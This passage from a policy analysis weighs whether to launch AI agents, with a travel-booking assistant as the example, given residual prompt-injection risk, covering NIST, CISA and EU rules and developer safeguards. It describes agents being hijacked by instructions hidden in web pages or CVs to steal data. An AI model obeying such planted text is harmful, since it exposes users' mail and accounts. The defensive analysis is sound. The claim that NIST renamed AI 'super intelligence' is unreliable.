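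American work on agents is at an earlier stage. In January, CAISI (2026), the AI centre at NIST, asked the public for ways to measure and improve the security of agents, and named hijacking as one of the dangers. In November, Vassilev and colleagues published a draft of the next edition of their attack taxonomy. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on agents and indexes them separately, and is taking comments until 18 December. These documents use "super intelligence" for what NIST used to call artificial intelligence, following an executive order of 29 September 2026.

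A taxonomy can help the travel company name its threats but not decide when to launch. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* may help more with that decision. An overlay is a set of security controls adapted to one kind of system, and NIST plans one for single agents and another for groups of agents. By late October, the only draft listed was an outline for predictive AI, which does not cover agents.

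NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. Its definition of a control incident covers only actions that neither the operator nor an attacker directed. A travel assistant that steals data because it followed an attacker's instructions on a web page would therefore fall outside the definition, but the advice on collecting evidence and containing an agent would still be useful. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice about a meeting, lists the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users as future work. Until someone settles it, the travel company should specify the division in its contract with the model's provider.

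Article 15 of the EU AI Act legally requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the protections must cover poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model fail. The Article sets no numerical threshold for "appropriate".

The EU has postponed these duties. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. A hotel-booking assistant is probably not high-risk under either category, but David C's example of a system that scores CVs probably is. Hidden text in a CV is the kind of outside interference that Article 15 addresses.

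Data protection law is the law most likely to bind the travel company now, because the assistant reads customers' email. Both the UK Code and the ETSI standard refer to companies' obligations under that law. None of the four documents that set out controls or duties (the joint guidance, the Code, the standard and Article 15) sets a maximum attack success rate for a service.

### Developers' own conditions for launch

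As a precaution, developers often give a new ability to a small group first. Anthropic began piloting its Chrome agent with 1,000 paying subscribers in August 2025, and Google began WebMCP as a public trial.

Anthropic also blocks its browser agent from some kinds of site, including banks. This safeguard is blunt but easy to test, since the agent either opens the site or doesn't. But a list of blocked categories will always miss some sites, and it doesn't protect against malicious pages in categories that are allowed, such as hotels.

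Developers also commonly require confirmation before sensitive actions, as in Meta's Rule of Two, though some now ask for it less often and rely more on classifiers.

Whether a safeguard is on by default matters as much as whether it exists. Claude Cowork always runs with Anthropic's injection probes, but OpenClaw's separate containers protect only the users who turn them on. The travel company should count a safeguard towards a pass mark only if it is on by default, and should test with the settings a new customer gets.

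None of these developers appears to have published an attack success rate above which it would stop a launch. Anthropic publishes detailed results, but they don't show how many successful attacks would have delayed a release.

Without a public release threshold, customers have to trust that the developer would have held the product back if the test results had been worse. There are still reasons for caution about publishing one, because benchmarks change and a developer could meet a fixed number by choosing easier attacks. The developer could address these concerns by publishing the threshold together with the assumed attacker, the number of attempts and the safeguards in use, and by explaining any later change.

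### Launching with a known risk

Everyone in this dispute accepts that some risk of prompt injection will remain. They disagree about which products should launch anyway.

David C wants risk owners to understand that no product or appliance will remove the risk. If a system's security can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model. The six agencies behind the joint guidance similarly want organisations to prioritise resilience and reversibility over efficiency until standards and tests mature. Roesner and Kohlbrenner do not think agentic browsers are ready for the public.

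Their case is strongest for an agent that is signed in to all of a user's accounts. Nobody can set an upper limit on the harm, because it depends on which accounts those are. Ordinary users also can't judge the danger, and they bear much of the loss. A developer can accept a risk to its own money or reputation, but the theft of a medical letter harms a customer who never saw the results of the developer's tests.

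Developers answer that layers of protection can make successful attacks rare, and that gradual release limits the harm while they learn. Test results partly support this. Anthropic reports that about one attack in nine still worked with safeguards on early in the Chrome pilot, and that none worked in its browser tests with auto mode a year later. The tests were different, so the figures don't measure the improvement exactly, but it was clearly large. Real use also reveals attacks and awkward sites that laboratory tests would miss. And people who can't get a well-protected agent may use a less protected one.

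When a service is released gradually, a pilot with few security incidents is weak evidence that a launch to millions of users will also have few. A small pilot shows how an agent copes with ordinary websites and careless injections, but it may attract few serious attackers, because 1,000 users are hardly worth the effort. The incentive to attack grows with the number of users and the value of what the agent can reach.

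Much of the disagreement is about whether the worst case has a limit. If a travel assistant can pay only one approved price to one approved hotel, the company can calculate the largest possible loss, promise to refund it and tell customers in advance. Launching with that risk is defensible even if the model is sometimes fooled. Unrestricted mailbox access has no comparable limit, even if attacks rarely succeed, because the disclosure can't be undone once a stranger has read an email. The company should launch summaries first, then email access through a filter that passes on only dates and reference numbers, then capped payments. It should leave out general mailbox access, however well the model scores.
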